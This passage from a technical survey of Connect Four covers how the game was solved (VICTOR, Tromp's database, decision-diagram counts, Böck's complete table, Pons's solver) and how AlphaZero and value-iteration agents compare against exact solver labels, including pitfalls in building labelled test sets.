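| c1 or e1 | Draw | Second player at least draws |
| d1 | First player wins | None |

Allen established almost all of these values by exhaustive search, but used Allis's argument that c1 leads to a draw. Allen also found that, counting mirror images as the same position, the first player wins 14 of the 25 positions after two plies, the second player wins five and six are drawn. After three plies, the first player wins 18 of 121, the second player wins 74 and 29 are drawn.

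The rules also miss wins on smaller boards. Tromp's search results show that the second player wins on boards six columns wide and four or six rows high, where VICTOR had proved only that the second player can at least draw.

### Searching where the rules fail

To settle d1, Allis combined the rules with conspiracy-number search, which D. A. McAllester had recently proposed. VICTOR gives each position one of three labels: a first-player win, at least a draw for the second player, or unclear. For an unclear position, the search keeps two numbers, W and D. W is the smallest number of unclear positions further down the tree that would have to turn out to be first-player wins to prove a win for the first player. D is the corresponding number for proving that the second player at least draws.

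If the first player is to move in a new unclear position with seven legal moves, W is 1 and D is 7, because one winning move is enough but a draw requires that all seven fail to win. If the second player is to move, the numbers are the other way round. Once the search has looked at the moves from a position, it combines their numbers:

- First player to move: W is the smallest W among the moves, and D is the sum of their Ds.
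- Second player to move: W is the sum of the Ws, and D is the smallest D.

The search compares W and D at the starting position and pursues whichever result has the lower number. It follows the moves with the lowest numbers for that result until it reaches a position it hasn't expanded. It then applies the rules to every position one move later, updates the numbers back up the tree and repeats.

This works well when one side has few options. In the forced sequence that led to the a3 threat above, the second player had only one sensible reply each time, so W stayed at 1 and the search followed the sequence to the win. The search works badly when many moves look equally promising, as Allis found when he tried it on a position after a very poor first reply by the second player. It examined 10,000 positions without a result. The first player had many ways to win, but in most of them didn't yet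 have the odd threat that the rules require.

In such cases, VICTOR uses the numbers to choose a move and starts a new search from the position after it. If the first player is to move, it picks the move with the lowest W/D. Suppose one move has W = 10 and D = 15 and another has W = 11 and D = 200. A win looks about equally easy to prove after either move, but a draw looks much harder to prove after the second, so VICTOR tries the second. The search is depth-first, so VICTOR follows one move until it has a result and tries an alternative only if that result is bad for the player who chose the move. A poor choice slows the search but can't make its result wrong.

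VICTOR also stores every position it has solved, so it can reuse the result when a different order of moves leads to the same position. It can also reuse one result for many similar positions, because it treats mirror images as the same position and ignores the colour of discs that can no longer be part of any line.

### The four replies to d1

Because the board is symmetric, VICTOR had to examine only four replies to d1: a1, b1, c1 and d2. The first player wins with e1 after a1 and with f1 after b1. Allis found the b1 variation remarkably easy, though one branch took a few hours.

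If the second player replies d2, the first player's only winning move is d3. The second player's best try is then d4, and the first player has to play d5. Most of the second player's moves now lose quickly, but b1 does not. The first player answers b2, which led to the hardest position in this variation, where VICTOR needed a long search to prove the win.

After c1, VICTOR's numbers favoured f1, but Allis thought c2 looked better and tried it first. Another long search showed that c2 only draws, if play continues like this:

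1. d1 c1
2. c2 c3
3. c4 g1

Allen had believed the same idea and writes that both of them wasted many computer-hours looking for a win here. Allis then went back to f1, which does win. The hardest defence to beat was g1, which the first player answers with f2. Allis took the episode as evidence that human intuition isn't good enough to really understand the game. Two expert players had also believed that the second player could at least draw from the starting position.

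The proofs for the four replies took about 350 hours of processor time on two Sun-4 computers. Hardware problems and wrong choices of variation brought the total to more than 1,000 hours. In a later comparison on similar hardware, Allis put Allen's brute-force calculation at 300 hours, so the rules hadn't saved any time at first. With one more rule and a different search method, VICTOR needed less than 25 hours.

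Allis extracted the relevant winning lines from the stored results and combined them into a database of about half a million positions. On its turn, VICTOR checks whether any of its moves leads to a position in the database. If none does, it applies the rules to the position after each move, which will prove that at least one of those positions is a win. VICTOR can therefore always win when moving first, taking at most a few seconds per move.

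### Sound rules that don't decide every position

VICTOR's rules are sound, so a complete set of refutations proves the claimed result. But the rules are incomplete. After d1 they prove nothing, and after a1 they prove only that the second player doesn't lose. Allis doesn't give the share of positions that the rules can decide, and the original program is lost. RustRepo's *VICTOR*, which describes a modern version, doesn't give a figure either, but it confirms that the rules sometimes fail to settle a position.

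Better rules can narrow the gap. Allis added Baseclaim and Specialbefore after finding positions that VICTOR should have been able to settle, and he expected further study to turn up more rules, mostly for special situations. In the Hacker News thread *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, Tromp describes a newer weak solution by the developer 2swap as a more general and streamlined version of Allis's approach. It also chooses winning moves that keep the search tree small.

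Even with a list of every threat and every securable square, VICTOR can settle some positions only by searching. For example, Allen and Allis both knew a great deal about threats but still expected a win in the line after d1 and c1, which is a draw. Threat structure and exact value are therefore different things to look for in a neural network.

When VICTOR's rules settle a position, information about threats and control of zugzwang may be enough to work out the result, so a probe that predicts the position's exact value could be relying on that information alone. Positions that the rules leave open are a harder test, because a probe that predicts their values must be using something beyond what the rules can prove.

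## Databases and solvers that label every position

Testing a network on positions that VICTOR's rules do not resolve requires another source of exact values, either a table that stores them or a solver that computes them on request.

### Tromp's 8-ply database

After the two proofs of 1988, Tromp set out to solve Connect Four strongly and computed the exact value of every position after eight plies. This took about 40,000 workstation-hours at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam.

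Tromp's database covers only the 184,275 positions after eight plies, and the compressed file takes up 12 kilobytes. It still makes the whole game solvable in practice, because the first eight plies take the most computation to search. A program can search forward from an earlier position to the eighth ply and look up the values there, and it can search from a later position to the end of the game within seconds.

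Part of the database has been public since 1995 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a collection of datasets for testing learning programs. As Tromp (1995), in *Connect-4*, describes it, this part has 67,557 positions. It leaves out those in which a player has already won or the next move is forced, for example because the opponent threatens to complete a line. Each entry lists the contents of the 42 squares and the exact value for the first player:

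| Value for the first player | Positions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 44,473 | 65.8% |
| Loss | 16,635 | 24.6% |
| Draw | 6,449 | 9.5% |

A program that always answers "win" is therefore right in 65.8% of cases, which is the baseline for any accuracy on this dataset. The positions are also very similar. They all have eight discs, the first player is always next to move, and neither player faces an urgent threat. A good result here is weak evidence of how well a program would judge a position with 20 discs.

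### Counting positions with decision diagrams

Allis had only an upper bound for the number of positions. *Symbolic Classification of General Two-Player Games* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2008) gave the exact number, 4,531,985,219,092. This count includes finished games and treats mirror images as separate positions. Tromp later got the same number by going through the positions one at a time, which took about 10,000 hours. *On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2011) reports that Edelkamp and Kissmann's own computation took about 15 hours.

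They were faster because they worked with whole sets of positions, storing each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about a position. Following the answers from the top of the chart shows whether the position belongs to the set.

Take a column with only three squares, and the set of ways in which discs can fill it. Because discs fall to the bottom, no disc can lie above an empty square. Four questions are enough to check this:

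1. Is the bottom square full? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Is the middle square full? If yes, the column is possible, whatever the top square holds. If no, go to question 4.
3. Is the middle square full? If yes, the column is impossible. If no, go to question 4.
4. Is the top square full? If yes, the column is impossible. If no, it is possible.

The diagram saves space by skipping a question when the answer makes no difference, as in the first case of question 2, and by using question 4 for two paths. A column of six squares needs ten questions, so the standard board's seven columns need 70. Those 70 questions cover all 823,543 combinations of column heights.

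The real diagrams also have to record which player owns each disc. Edelkamp and Kissmann needed 84,088,763 nodes, or questions, to represent all the positions. Storing the positions one by one in the same encoding would have taken nearly 43.8 terabytes.

Most of the nodes are needed because the game stops when someone wins. Edelkamp and Kissmann proved that if play continued after four in a row, the diagram for each ply would grow only polynomially with the size of the board. But a diagram that recognises a completed line grows exponentially with the length of the board's shorter side.

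They explain this with a simpler problem, in which a diagram has to check whether both squares are full in at least one of n pairs. If it tests the two squares of each pair in succession, it needs 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two end points. If it first tests one square from every pair, it has to distinguish every combination of results before it tests the other squares, and needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. For 20 pairs, the first order needs 42 nodes and the second about two million. Every square on a Connect Four board has neighbours in several directions, so no order can keep all neighbouring squares together.

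### The complete table of 2025

Edelkamp and Kissmann counted Connect Four's positions in 2008 but couldn't finish computing their values because the computation needed more than their machine's 16 GB of memory. Böck completed it in 2025 with a more compact encoding.

The earlier encoding used two bits for each square and one for the side to move, 85 in all. Böck uses seven bits for each column and one for the side to move, 50 in all. The highest 1 in a column marks the lowest empty square. Below it, a 1 is a first player's disc and a 0 is a second player's. If the first player has d1 and the second player has d2, the d column reads 1010000 from the bottom up. The seventh bit is needed because a full column has its marker above the top row. In Böck's program, this encoding reduced the diagram for all positions from about 95 million nodes to 60 million.

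The program first works forwards from the empty board. It takes the set of positions at one ply, removes the finished games and applies every legal move to the whole set at once to get the set for the next ply. It then works backwards from the full boards at ply 42, applying the negamax recursion to whole sets. At each ply, it first marks an unfinished position as won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It then marks any other position as drawn if some move leads to a drawn position, and the rest as lost, including games the opponent has just won.

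The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. The table takes up 89.6 GB, or about 0.16 bits per position, compared with two bits in the database that Allis considered. The table stores only the won and lost sets, since every other position is a draw. Its largest part, for ply 27, has over 1.1 billion nodes. Böck cites an earlier estimate by Edelkamp, Kissmann and a colleague that their mixed method would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB.

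The table gives each position's result but not its distance to the end of the game, so it can't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Böck therefore added a search that uses the table to avoid losing moves. The search takes 9.2 seconds to find the length of the first player's win from the empty board, compared with 128 seconds without the table. Böck also computed the distances for all 184,275 positions after eight plies, which makes most later queries almost instant.

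### Pons's solver and its score

Most people who need labels use a solver rather than download a table of this size. Boige and colleagues, for instance, used one by Pascal Pons, which is also available on his website, *Connect 4 Solver*. It runs an alpha-beta search, a form of look-ahead that skips moves once they can no longer affect the result. For example, if a player has a move that draws, and the search finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move, it can skip the other replies to that second move. The solver also stores positions it has searched and has an opening book for the early game.

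The solver gives every position a score for the player to move. If that player can complete a line immediately and there are m discs on the board, the score is

(43 − m) / 2, rounded down.

To score an unfinished position, the solver takes the score after each legal move, reverses its sign and keeps the highest result, as *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes. Positive scores are wins for the player to move, negative scores are losses and 0 is a draw. The best move is the one with the highest score, which is the fastest win if one exists and the slowest loss if every move loses.

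The size of the score measures how early the win comes, counting back from a full board. *connect-four-solver*, a separate program written in Rust, uses the same scale. A score of 1 means that the player wins with their last disc, 2 with their second-to-last, and so on, so a score of size s means that the winner uses 22 − s discs in total. The empty board scores 1. The maximum is 18, because the earliest possible win is on the seventh ply, when six discs are already on the board.

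The position with ten winning squares from the section on zugzwang shows what the score adds. It has 24 discs, and the first player (X) is to move.

```
6  O  .  O  O  O  .  .
5  O  .  X  X  X  .  .
4  X  .  X  X  X  .  .
3  O  .  X  X  X  .  .
2  O  .  O  O  O  .  .
1  O  .  X  X  O  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

If the first player plays b1, the second player can win on b2. There are 25 discs on the board after b1, so the second player's score is (43 − 25) / 2 = 9, and b1 is worth −9 to the first player. The move f1 is worth −9 for the same reason.

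If the first player plays g1, the second player has to reply g2, because playing b1 or f1 would let the first player win on the square above. Once the g column is full, the second player wins as before, now with 31 discs on the board, for a score of (43 − 31) / 2 = 6. Both the move g1 and the position are therefore worth −6.

| Move | Result for the first player | Solver score |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | Loss | −9 |
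| f1 | Loss | −9 |
| g1 | Loss | −6 |

All three moves lead to the same result, so the first player can't make a mistake here if moves are judged by result alone, but only g1 is correct if they are judged by score. An agent's error rate can therefore depend heavily on which kind of label a study uses.

AlphaZero's value target is the result of the game, so a loss after two plies has the same target as a loss after eight. Training could still teach the program to prefer g1, because the second player has several chances to go wrong while the g column fills up, and the first player will win some training games as a result. After b1, the second player only has to complete a line. A preference for slower losses could therefore come from opponents' mistakes, and doesn't show that the network can calculate how far away a loss is.

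Distances take more work to compute than results. *connect-four-solver* finds a score by repeatedly testing whether it is above a chosen number, which narrows the range until one value is left. Testing whether the score is above 0 and whether it is below 0 would be enough to find just the result.

### Which labels are exact

Böck's table and a solver that has finished its search both give exact labels. A search that stops early gives only estimates, which can be badly wrong as labels even when they lead to good moves. When Edelkamp and Kissmann couldn't finish their calculation in 2008, they ran a Monte Carlo tree search from the empty board instead. After nearly 100,000 simulations, it correctly rated d1 as the best opening move. But it valued the empty board at only 18.3, although the first player can force a win, which is worth 100 on the same scale.

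A label that names a single best move can also mislead. In the position above, b1 and f1 have the same score, and in other positions several moves tie for the highest score. A program that picks a different move from the solver's hasn't made a mistake if both moves have the same value. It is safest to store the value of every legal move and accept any that ties for best.

Labels also differ in point of view. The UCI dataset gives the value for the first player, while Pons's solver gives it for the player to move. The two agree at eight plies but have opposite signs for every won or lost position with an odd number of discs, so combining the sources without converting them would mislabel those positions.

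### How sampling changes the labels

The mix of wins, draws and losses changes a lot as the board fills up. The shares below come from Böck's counts, and the last three columns cover only unfinished positions.

| Discs on the board | Games already finished | Player to move wins | Draw | Player to move loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| 9 | 3% | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| 16 | 10% | 72% | 3% | 25% |
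| 24 | 24% | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 41 | 55% | 29% | 71% | 0% |

At most stages of the game, the player to move usually wins. If a dataset contains positions from many plies and gives all values for the first player, a probe can beat chance just by working out whose turn it is. If the values are for the player to move, it can do well by nearly always answering "win". Draws are so rare in the middle of the game that a probe that misses all of them but gets everything else right is still about 98% accurate. It therefore helps to report accuracy separately for wins, draws and losses, and to compare it with a baseline that uses only the number of discs.

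Sampling uniformly from all positions creates another imbalance. About two-thirds of them have between 29 and 35 discs, so most of the sample would come from late in the game, when little is left to calculate. Many would also be finished games, in which a completed line already shows who won.

Researchers usually take positions from games, so the quality of play affects which positions they get. Players who move at random often miss wins and fail to block lines, so a simple threat decides many of the positions. With perfect play from the empty board, the first player is winning at every ply, so all the labels are the same.

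The labels are still limited when only one side plays perfectly, as in the games that Takizawa's intermediate solution covers. If the first player plays perfectly, every position is a first-player win. If the second player plays perfectly, the first player loses the win with their first mistake and never gets it back.

A more varied sample needs positions reached through mistakes by both sides. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image generators to mark the best move on a picture of the board. For Connect Four, they mixed random moves with moves that preserve the exact value, and labelled the positions with Pons's solver. This gives positions that random play alone would seldom reach, but it doesn't balance the labels. Of their 1,000 hard test positions, 936 were won, so a program that always answered "won"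 would be right 93.6% of the time. The set is therefore much better for testing whether a program keeps a win than whether it can recognise one.

Test sets can also classify positions separately by how late they are in the game and how difficult they are. *Training a Connect Four Agent*, a tutorial for an AlphaZero program, uses solver test sets with three stages and three levels of difficulty. Beginning positions are at most 14 plies into the game and end positions more than 28. Easy positions are fewer than 14 plies from the end under perfect play and hard ones more than 28. Only beginning positions can be hard, because a board with 15 or more discs has at most 27 empty squares. Every end position is easy, because at most 13 squares are empty. An agent that does worse on hard positions may therefore have trouble with openings in general. To find out, one has to compare its results on easy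 and hard beginning positions.

### Mirror images in training and test sets

A position and its mirror image always have the same value. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a program may get the test position right by memorizing the training position.

If a dataset includes every position and its mirror image, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the entries to training, about 80% of the test positions that aren't their own mirror image will have their counterpart in the training set. This overlap is also a problem for probes. If a network has learned to treat mirror images alike, their activations may contain much the same information, and a probe with enough capacity could memorise values instead of finding a general pattern.

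To keep a position and its mirror image from being split between the training and test sets, researchers can give both the same identifier, such as whichever of their two encodings comes first alphabetically, and split the data by that identifier. This also keeps identical positions reached through different move orders together. The UCI dataset's description doesn't specify how it treats mirror images, so anyone who uses it should check for them before splitting the data.

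Positions from the same game cause a similar problem. Two successive positions differ by a single disc, and unless the player made a mistake, the result under perfect play is the same. Putting one in the training set and the other in the test set therefore makes the test too easy. Razlighi and colleagues avoided both problems by taking only one position from each game and removing mirror images within and between their training and test sets.

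## Self-play agents checked move by move against a perfect solver

A solver can grade a self-play agent's moves without using the network that produced them. Brent Kong, Tejas Ram and Tony Yu did this for Connect Four in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They found that a standard AlphaZero agent matched the solver on most moves but never played a whole game without a mistake.

Kong and colleagues' network starts with a 3 × 3 convolution, which combines the contents of each square with those of its neighbours. A stack of residual blocks follows, each adding the output of two more convolutions to its own input. The search uses the PUCT formula, with noise added to the first move's probabilities during training. The team trained the agent three times from different random seeds, each time for 20 rounds of 700 self-play games.

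The three trained agents then played 60 games against themselves. Pons's solver scored the legal moves in every position, and an agent's move counted as a match if no other move scored higher. The agents matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. On average, they made 0.87 matching moves before their first mistake. Kong and colleagues also tested them on 56 sampled positions, where they matched the solver 58.9% of the time.

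### Eight mistakes in one game

The solver's score depends on how soon the game ends, so a slower win counts as a mistake under this measure. One of the standard agent's published games shows how much this matters. The game lasted 39 plies, and the solver disagreed with eight of them:

| Ply | Player | Move played | Best moves | Best score | Score of move played | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
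| 1 | First | f1 | d1 | +1 | −1 | Win becomes loss |
| 3 | First | c1 | e2, f2 | −1 | −2 | Faster loss |
| 4 | Second | c2 | e2 | +2 | +1 | Slower win |
| 9 | First | e6 | a1, c3, d1, f2, g1 | −1 | −3 | Faster loss |
| 10 | Second | a1 | d1 | +3 | 0 | Win becomes draw |
| 11 | First | c3 | a2 | 0 | −2 | Draw becomes loss |
| 14 | Second | c6 | f2 | +2 | 0 | Win becomes draw |
| 22 | Second | d2 | b1, f2, g2 | 0 | −2 | Draw becomes loss |

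Three of these moves leave the result unchanged. On the fourth ply, for example, the second player could have won with their 20th disc, but chose a move that wins with their 21st. If only the result counts, the agent got 34 of 39 moves right (87%) instead of 31 (79%). *Training a Connect Four Agent* uses this more lenient standard, counting a move as a mistake only if another move would have led to a better result.

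The match rate can also make an agent look better than it is. In ten positions of this game, every legal move had the same score, so any move would have matched the solver. The agent matched it in 21 of the other 29 positions, or 72%. All eight mistakes came in the first 22 of the game's 39 plies.

However, five mistakes changed the result, starting with the first move, so the agent's trouble with perfect play goes beyond winning slowly.

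### Adding the solver's moves to the training loss

Kong and colleagues suspected that self-play gives the network too weak a signal about which moves are best. They trained a second agent, AZAL (short for AlphaZero Auxiliary Loss), with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ_aux · L_aux

The first two terms are AlphaZero's usual policy and value losses. L_aux is lower when the policy head gives more probability to the solver's best moves, and the constant λ_aux weights this term.

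After each round of self-play, the program removes duplicate move sequences, sends the rest to the solver and stores the set of best moves with each position. The search does not use the solver, and the value head still learns from the results of self-play games.

| | Standard agent | AZAL |
|---|---|---|
| Matching moves in 60 games | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Games without a mistake | 0 | 0 |
| Average matching moves before the first mistake | 0.87 | 5.28 |
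| Average longest run of matching moves | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Matches in 56 sampled positions | 58.9% | 76.8% |

AZAL made its first mistake later but still disagreed with the solver on about one move in seven, so the abstract's phrase "near-perfect play" is too generous. In Chomp, by contrast, the extra loss led to 60 games without a mistake on one of the boards.

Some improvement was to be expected, because the extra loss term rewards exactly what the test measures. It also trains AZAL to prefer faster wins and slower losses, which ordinary AlphaZero is not directly trained to do. AZAL's published game has three mistakes, all of which change the result. The standard agent's game has five mistakes that change the result and three that affect only how quickly the game ends. One game from each agent proves little, but the gain in the match rate may partly reflect better timing. Counting the mistakes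 that change the result separately would show how much.

### How self-play produces wrong value targets

Kong and colleagues also looked for positions that the player to move should have lost but went on to win. In the standard agent's 60 games, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions (14.4%). They take this as evidence that self-play corrupts the value head's training targets.

The game with eight mistakes contains such a position. After 12 plies, the first player (X) is to move:

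```
6  .  .  .  .  X  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  O  .  .
4  .  .  O  .  X  .  .
3  .  .  X  .  O  .  .
2  .  .  O  .  X  .  .
1  O  .  X  .  O  X  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The solver gives this position a score of −2, so its exact value is −1. The first player chose c5, one of four equally good moves. The second player could then have won with f2 but played c6, after which the position was drawn. It was still drawn seven plies later, with the second player to move:

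```
6  O  .  O  .  X  .  .
5  X  .  X  .  O  .  .
4  O  .  O  .  X  .  .
3  X  .  X  .  O  .  .
2  X  .  O  .  X  .  .
1  O  .  X  X  O  X  O
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The second player now played d2, which allowed the first player to take d3. With a3, c3 and d3, the first player had an odd threat on b3. Once the other columns filled up, the second player had to play b2, and the first player won on b3.

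If this had been a training game, the program would have stored the first position with a target of +1, because the first player won. Suppose the value head had estimated −0.9, close to the exact value of −1. Its squared error would be (−1 + 0.9)² = 0.01 against the exact value, but (1 + 0.9)² = 3.61 against the stored target. Training on that target would push the estimate up, away from the exact value.

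Only 18 of the game's 39 positions would get a correct target. Twelve would get a target with the wrong sign, and nine drawn positions would get a target of +1 or −1. For example, the position after the opening move f1 would count as a loss for the second player, even though f1 loses for the first player.

The figure of 117 leaves out many of these errors because it includes only positions where the player to move was losing but later won. Five positions in this game meet that condition. The figure excludes winning positions that the player to move went on to lose, and drawn positions that either side went on to win.

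However, the 60 games were played after training, so the 14.4% doesn't directly measure the training data. The positions also aren't independent, since one blunder can produce a series of wrong targets. And because training averages over many games, wrong targets leave the value head with a lasting error only if the agent keeps making the same mistakes.

### Do wrong targets explain the mistakes?

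AZAL can't settle this question, because its extra loss acts on the policy head and leaves the value targets unchanged. It played better by the solver's standard, but the losing side went on to win a slightly higher share of lost positions, 17.4% (150 of 863). Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit the simple explanation that better supervision always reduces such cases.

Other experiments further support their explanation. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021), in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, compared the usual target with several alternatives. In a small problem, the usual target failed to produce the best strategy, but a new one succeeded. The program stored a separate value for every position in a table, so a neural network's failure to generalise can't explain the difference. The new target and two others also led to faster training and better play in Connect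 Four.

Standard AlphaZero begins every training game from the empty board. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) also start games from positions that came up earlier in training, a method they call Go-Exploit. The games are shorter, so the same amount of data contains more than twice as many independent results. At the end of training, four variants of Go-Exploit scored between 59% and 64% against standard AlphaZero in Connect Four.

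This suggests that better value data helps, but Go-Exploit also explores more positions late in the game, which could account for some of the gain. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the agent's training positions the same and replacing only the value targets with exact values. AZAL makes the opposite change, adding exact information about moves while keeping the noisy results.

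### A fairly short training run

Another, simpler explanation for the mistakes is that the agent trained on relatively few games. Its twenty rounds of 700 games total 14,000, or roughly half a million positions. The agent in *Training a Connect Four Agent* trained on 75,000 games, and Trudeau and Bowling used about 88,000 for each standard AlphaZero run. Boige and colleagues trained their agents on about 150 million positions.

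The opening move f1 is another sign that the agent was not especially strong. Edelkamp and Kissmann's search, which had no neural network, correctly preferred d1. Even AZAL's losses were still fluctuating at the end of training. The results are therefore weak evidence about what AlphaZero can achieve in Connect Four with more training.

More training probably wouldn't remove every mistake, though. After more than five times as many games, the tutorial's agent rarely made mistakes that could be found by looking up to 14 moves ahead, but it still went wrong in openings and long-term plans. In the forum thread *I posted a new alphazero replica on github*, the tutorial's author writes that the full agent "barely reaches 20%" mistakes on the hardest test sets, while an agent should easily get close to 0% on the easy ones. These mistakes all change the game's result, so they aren't just failures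 to find the fastest win.

### What three seeds and 56 positions can show

The percentages for the sampled positions correspond to 33 matches out of 56 for the standard agent and 43 for AZAL. Even if the positions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 46% to 71% for the standard agent and 64% to 86% for AZAL. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the gap between the agents could be anywhere from 1 to 35 percentage points. AZAL is probably better on such positions, but it's unclear by how much.

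The 60 full games contain far more moves, but these come from only three trained networks of each kind. If one network learned to open with f1, it may repeat that mistake in game after game. Even with no real difference between the methods, all three AZAL networks would do better than all three standard ones by chance one time in 20. For comparison, Trudeau and Bowling used 30 training runs per method. Boige and colleagues used five for each AlphaZero setting and tested them on two sets of 1,500 positions.

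Some mistakes may also come from randomness in the test games, which can make an agent play a move it didn't rate highest. An agent that always plays its top-rated move repeats the same game, so testers usually let it choose other moves occasionally. Kong and colleagues' games must have varied in some way, because 20 identical games from each of three agents would give a total number of moves divisible by 20, and the total was 2,165.

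The basic finding that these agents don't play perfectly still holds, since a single bad move is enough to show it. It is uncertain how often they make bad moves, how much the extra loss helps, and whether a better-trained agent would do the same.

### From a wrong move to what the network represents

A match rate describes an agent's choices but doesn't identify the cause of a mistake. In the second diagram, for example, the move d2 gave up a draw. The network may not have represented b3 as a possible threat. It may have represented the threat but not computed that an odd threat favours the first player. Or its activations may have distinguished the drawn positions from the lost one, but the value head or the search still led to the wrong choice.

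It is just as unclear why an agent plays a correct move. The first player's reply, d3, was the only best move. An agent could find it by recognising the threat on b3, by searching far enough ahead or by favouring the centre column. Telling these explanations apart would require a probe for the threat on b3, followed by an intervention.

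## How accurate the learned position values are

Comparing the network's value estimates with exact values tests the network by itself, whereas checking an agent's moves against a solver tests the network and the search together. Boige and colleagues made this comparison for AlphaZero and for approximate value iteration (AVI), an older and simpler method that trains a network to predict values without using tree search in training. AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's, however many simulations AlphaZero used, but AlphaZero with search still played slightly better.

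### Two targets for one position

Both methods train the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate V(s) and a target. The targets are:

- AlphaZero: z(s) = the final result of the game for the player to move in s
- AVI: y(s) = the largest value of R(s,m) − V(s·m) over all legal moves m

R(s,m) is 1 if the move m wins immediately and 0 otherwise. V(s·m) is the network's current estimate for the position after m, and it counts as 0 if m ends the game. AVI's target is therefore the negamax recursion with the network's estimates in place of exact values. (The published formula also allows for a discount factor, which is set to 1 here.)

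The position with three empty squares from the first section shows how the targets can differ. The second player (O) is to move.

```
6  .  O  O  X  X  X  .
5  X  O  X  O  X  O  .
4  O  X  O  X  O  X  O
3  O  X  O  X  O  X  O
2  X  O  X  O  X  O  X
1  X  O  X  O  X  O  X
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The move a6 draws and g5 loses, so the exact value is 0. If the second player plays g5 in a training game and the first player wins with g6, AlphaZero's target for this position is −1.

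AVI's target doesn't depend on how the game continued. If the network's estimates for the first player are 0.1 after a6 and 0.7 after g5, the target is −0.1 (the larger of −0.1 and −0.7), which is much closer to the exact value.

AVI's target can also be wrong, because it relies on the network's own estimates. If the network had estimated −0.4 after g5, the target would be 0.4, as if the second player were doing well. But after g5 the first player can win immediately, so the target for that position is 1. Training raises the estimate there towards 1, so g5 then looks bad for the second player, and a6 determines the target for the position above.

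Correct values spread backwards from the end of the game in this way. If a table stored every position and each round updated all of them, correct values would reach the empty board within 42 rounds. Connect Four has too many positions for that, so AVI trains a network on positions from self-play. Before each move, the network evaluates the position after every legal move, and the program stores the target. The program then plays a random move 30% of the time and the highest-rated move otherwise.

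There was good reason to expect this training method to fail, because it combines three features that together can make the network's estimates grow without limit. The network generalises, so correcting one estimate changes others. Its training targets come from its own estimates. It also learns about best play from games with many random moves. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

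None of the 20 AVI runs on Connect Four did so. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that alternating turns may help, but they didn't test this. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, but an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one ply earlier, so the errors may partly cancel.

### The test positions and the four measures

Boige and colleagues used Pons's solver to label two sets of 1,500 positions. They drew the first set from random play and balanced it by stage of the game and distance to the end. The second came from games in which the solver played itself but sometimes made a random move, so its positions are more like those in competent play. For complete games against the solver, they used 406 openings of four plies.

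The AlphaZero runs used 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 simulations per move, with five random seeds for each setting, and the AVI runs used 20 seeds. Both methods used the same network design, except that AVI had no policy head, and both trained on the same number of positions for 2.4 million updates.

The study defines four measures:

- **Value error** is the average absolute difference between the network's estimate and the exact value.
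- **Regret** is the average loss in exact value from the agent's chosen moves. Turning a draw into a loss costs 1, and turning a win into a loss costs 2.
- **Error rate** is the share of games against the solver in which the agent gets a worse result than the exact value of the opening.
- **Blunder rate** counts moves that turn a certain win directly into a certain loss.

An agent that turns a win into a draw and later turns the draw into a loss has made an error but no blunder. The solver delays its losses as long as possible, which gives the agent more chances to make such an error. The published charts show the first three measures but not the blunder rate.

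A large value error doesn't necessarily lead to bad moves. If every estimate were half the exact value, the value error would be 0.5 in every won or lost position. But the estimates would still rank the moves correctly, so an agent that always chose the highest-rated move would have zero regret.

### Less accurate values, but strong moves

AlphaZero's value error fell as its search budget increased, but even with 512 simulations it stayed higher than AVI's, and the gap widened during training. AVI's estimates were at least competitive at every stage of the game and every level of difficulty.

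AVI chooses a move by evaluating the position after each legal move, which takes at most seven network evaluations. Its regret and error rate in Connect Four were close to those of the strongest AlphaZero agents, which used up to 512 evaluations per move.

In direct matches, AVI scored −0.09 ± 0.04 per game against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Without draws, that would mean AlphaZero won about 54.5% of the games. The 95% confidence interval doesn't include zero, so AlphaZero was slightly stronger. In Hex on a 7 × 7 board, AVI beat AlphaZero in the same comparison, scoring 0.38 ± 0.09.

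Training AVI on Connect Four took about two hours, compared with about two days for AlphaZero with 512 simulations. The runs used different machines, so these times are only a rough guide.

Part of the gap in value error exists because AlphaZero's value head learns the average result of imperfect training games, not the exact value of each position. In this study, the program chose each training move with probability proportional to its visit count throughout the game, so mistakes were likely even late in the game.

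The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the value target, because the two methods explore differently. AVI's random moves may have given it more training positions like those in the first test set. However, Willemsen and colleagues had already improved AlphaZero by changing its value target, so the target probably accounts for some of the difference.

To check whether their AlphaZero agents were unusually weak, Boige and colleagues also tested an agent trained with AlphaZero.jl, the software library used in *Training a Connect Four Agent*. With 600 simulations, this agent performed about as well as their strongest AlphaZero agent.

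AlphaZero.jl differs in that it uses a convolutional network and makes fewer random choices as the game goes on. It can also merge identical positions from different games and average their targets, which reduces the noise from single games. Because of these differences, the test shows only that the baseline was reasonably strong, not which features of AlphaZero.jl help.

### The same search with different values

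Boige and colleagues tested whether more accurate position values would improve AlphaZero's play by keeping its policy head and search but taking the values from the AVI network. The hybrid had a lower error rate against the solver at every search budget they tried, even though AlphaZero's policy head had been trained alongside its own value head. Since only the values had changed, AlphaZero's less accurate estimates must have been losing it games, which means search did not correct all of the value head's mistakes.

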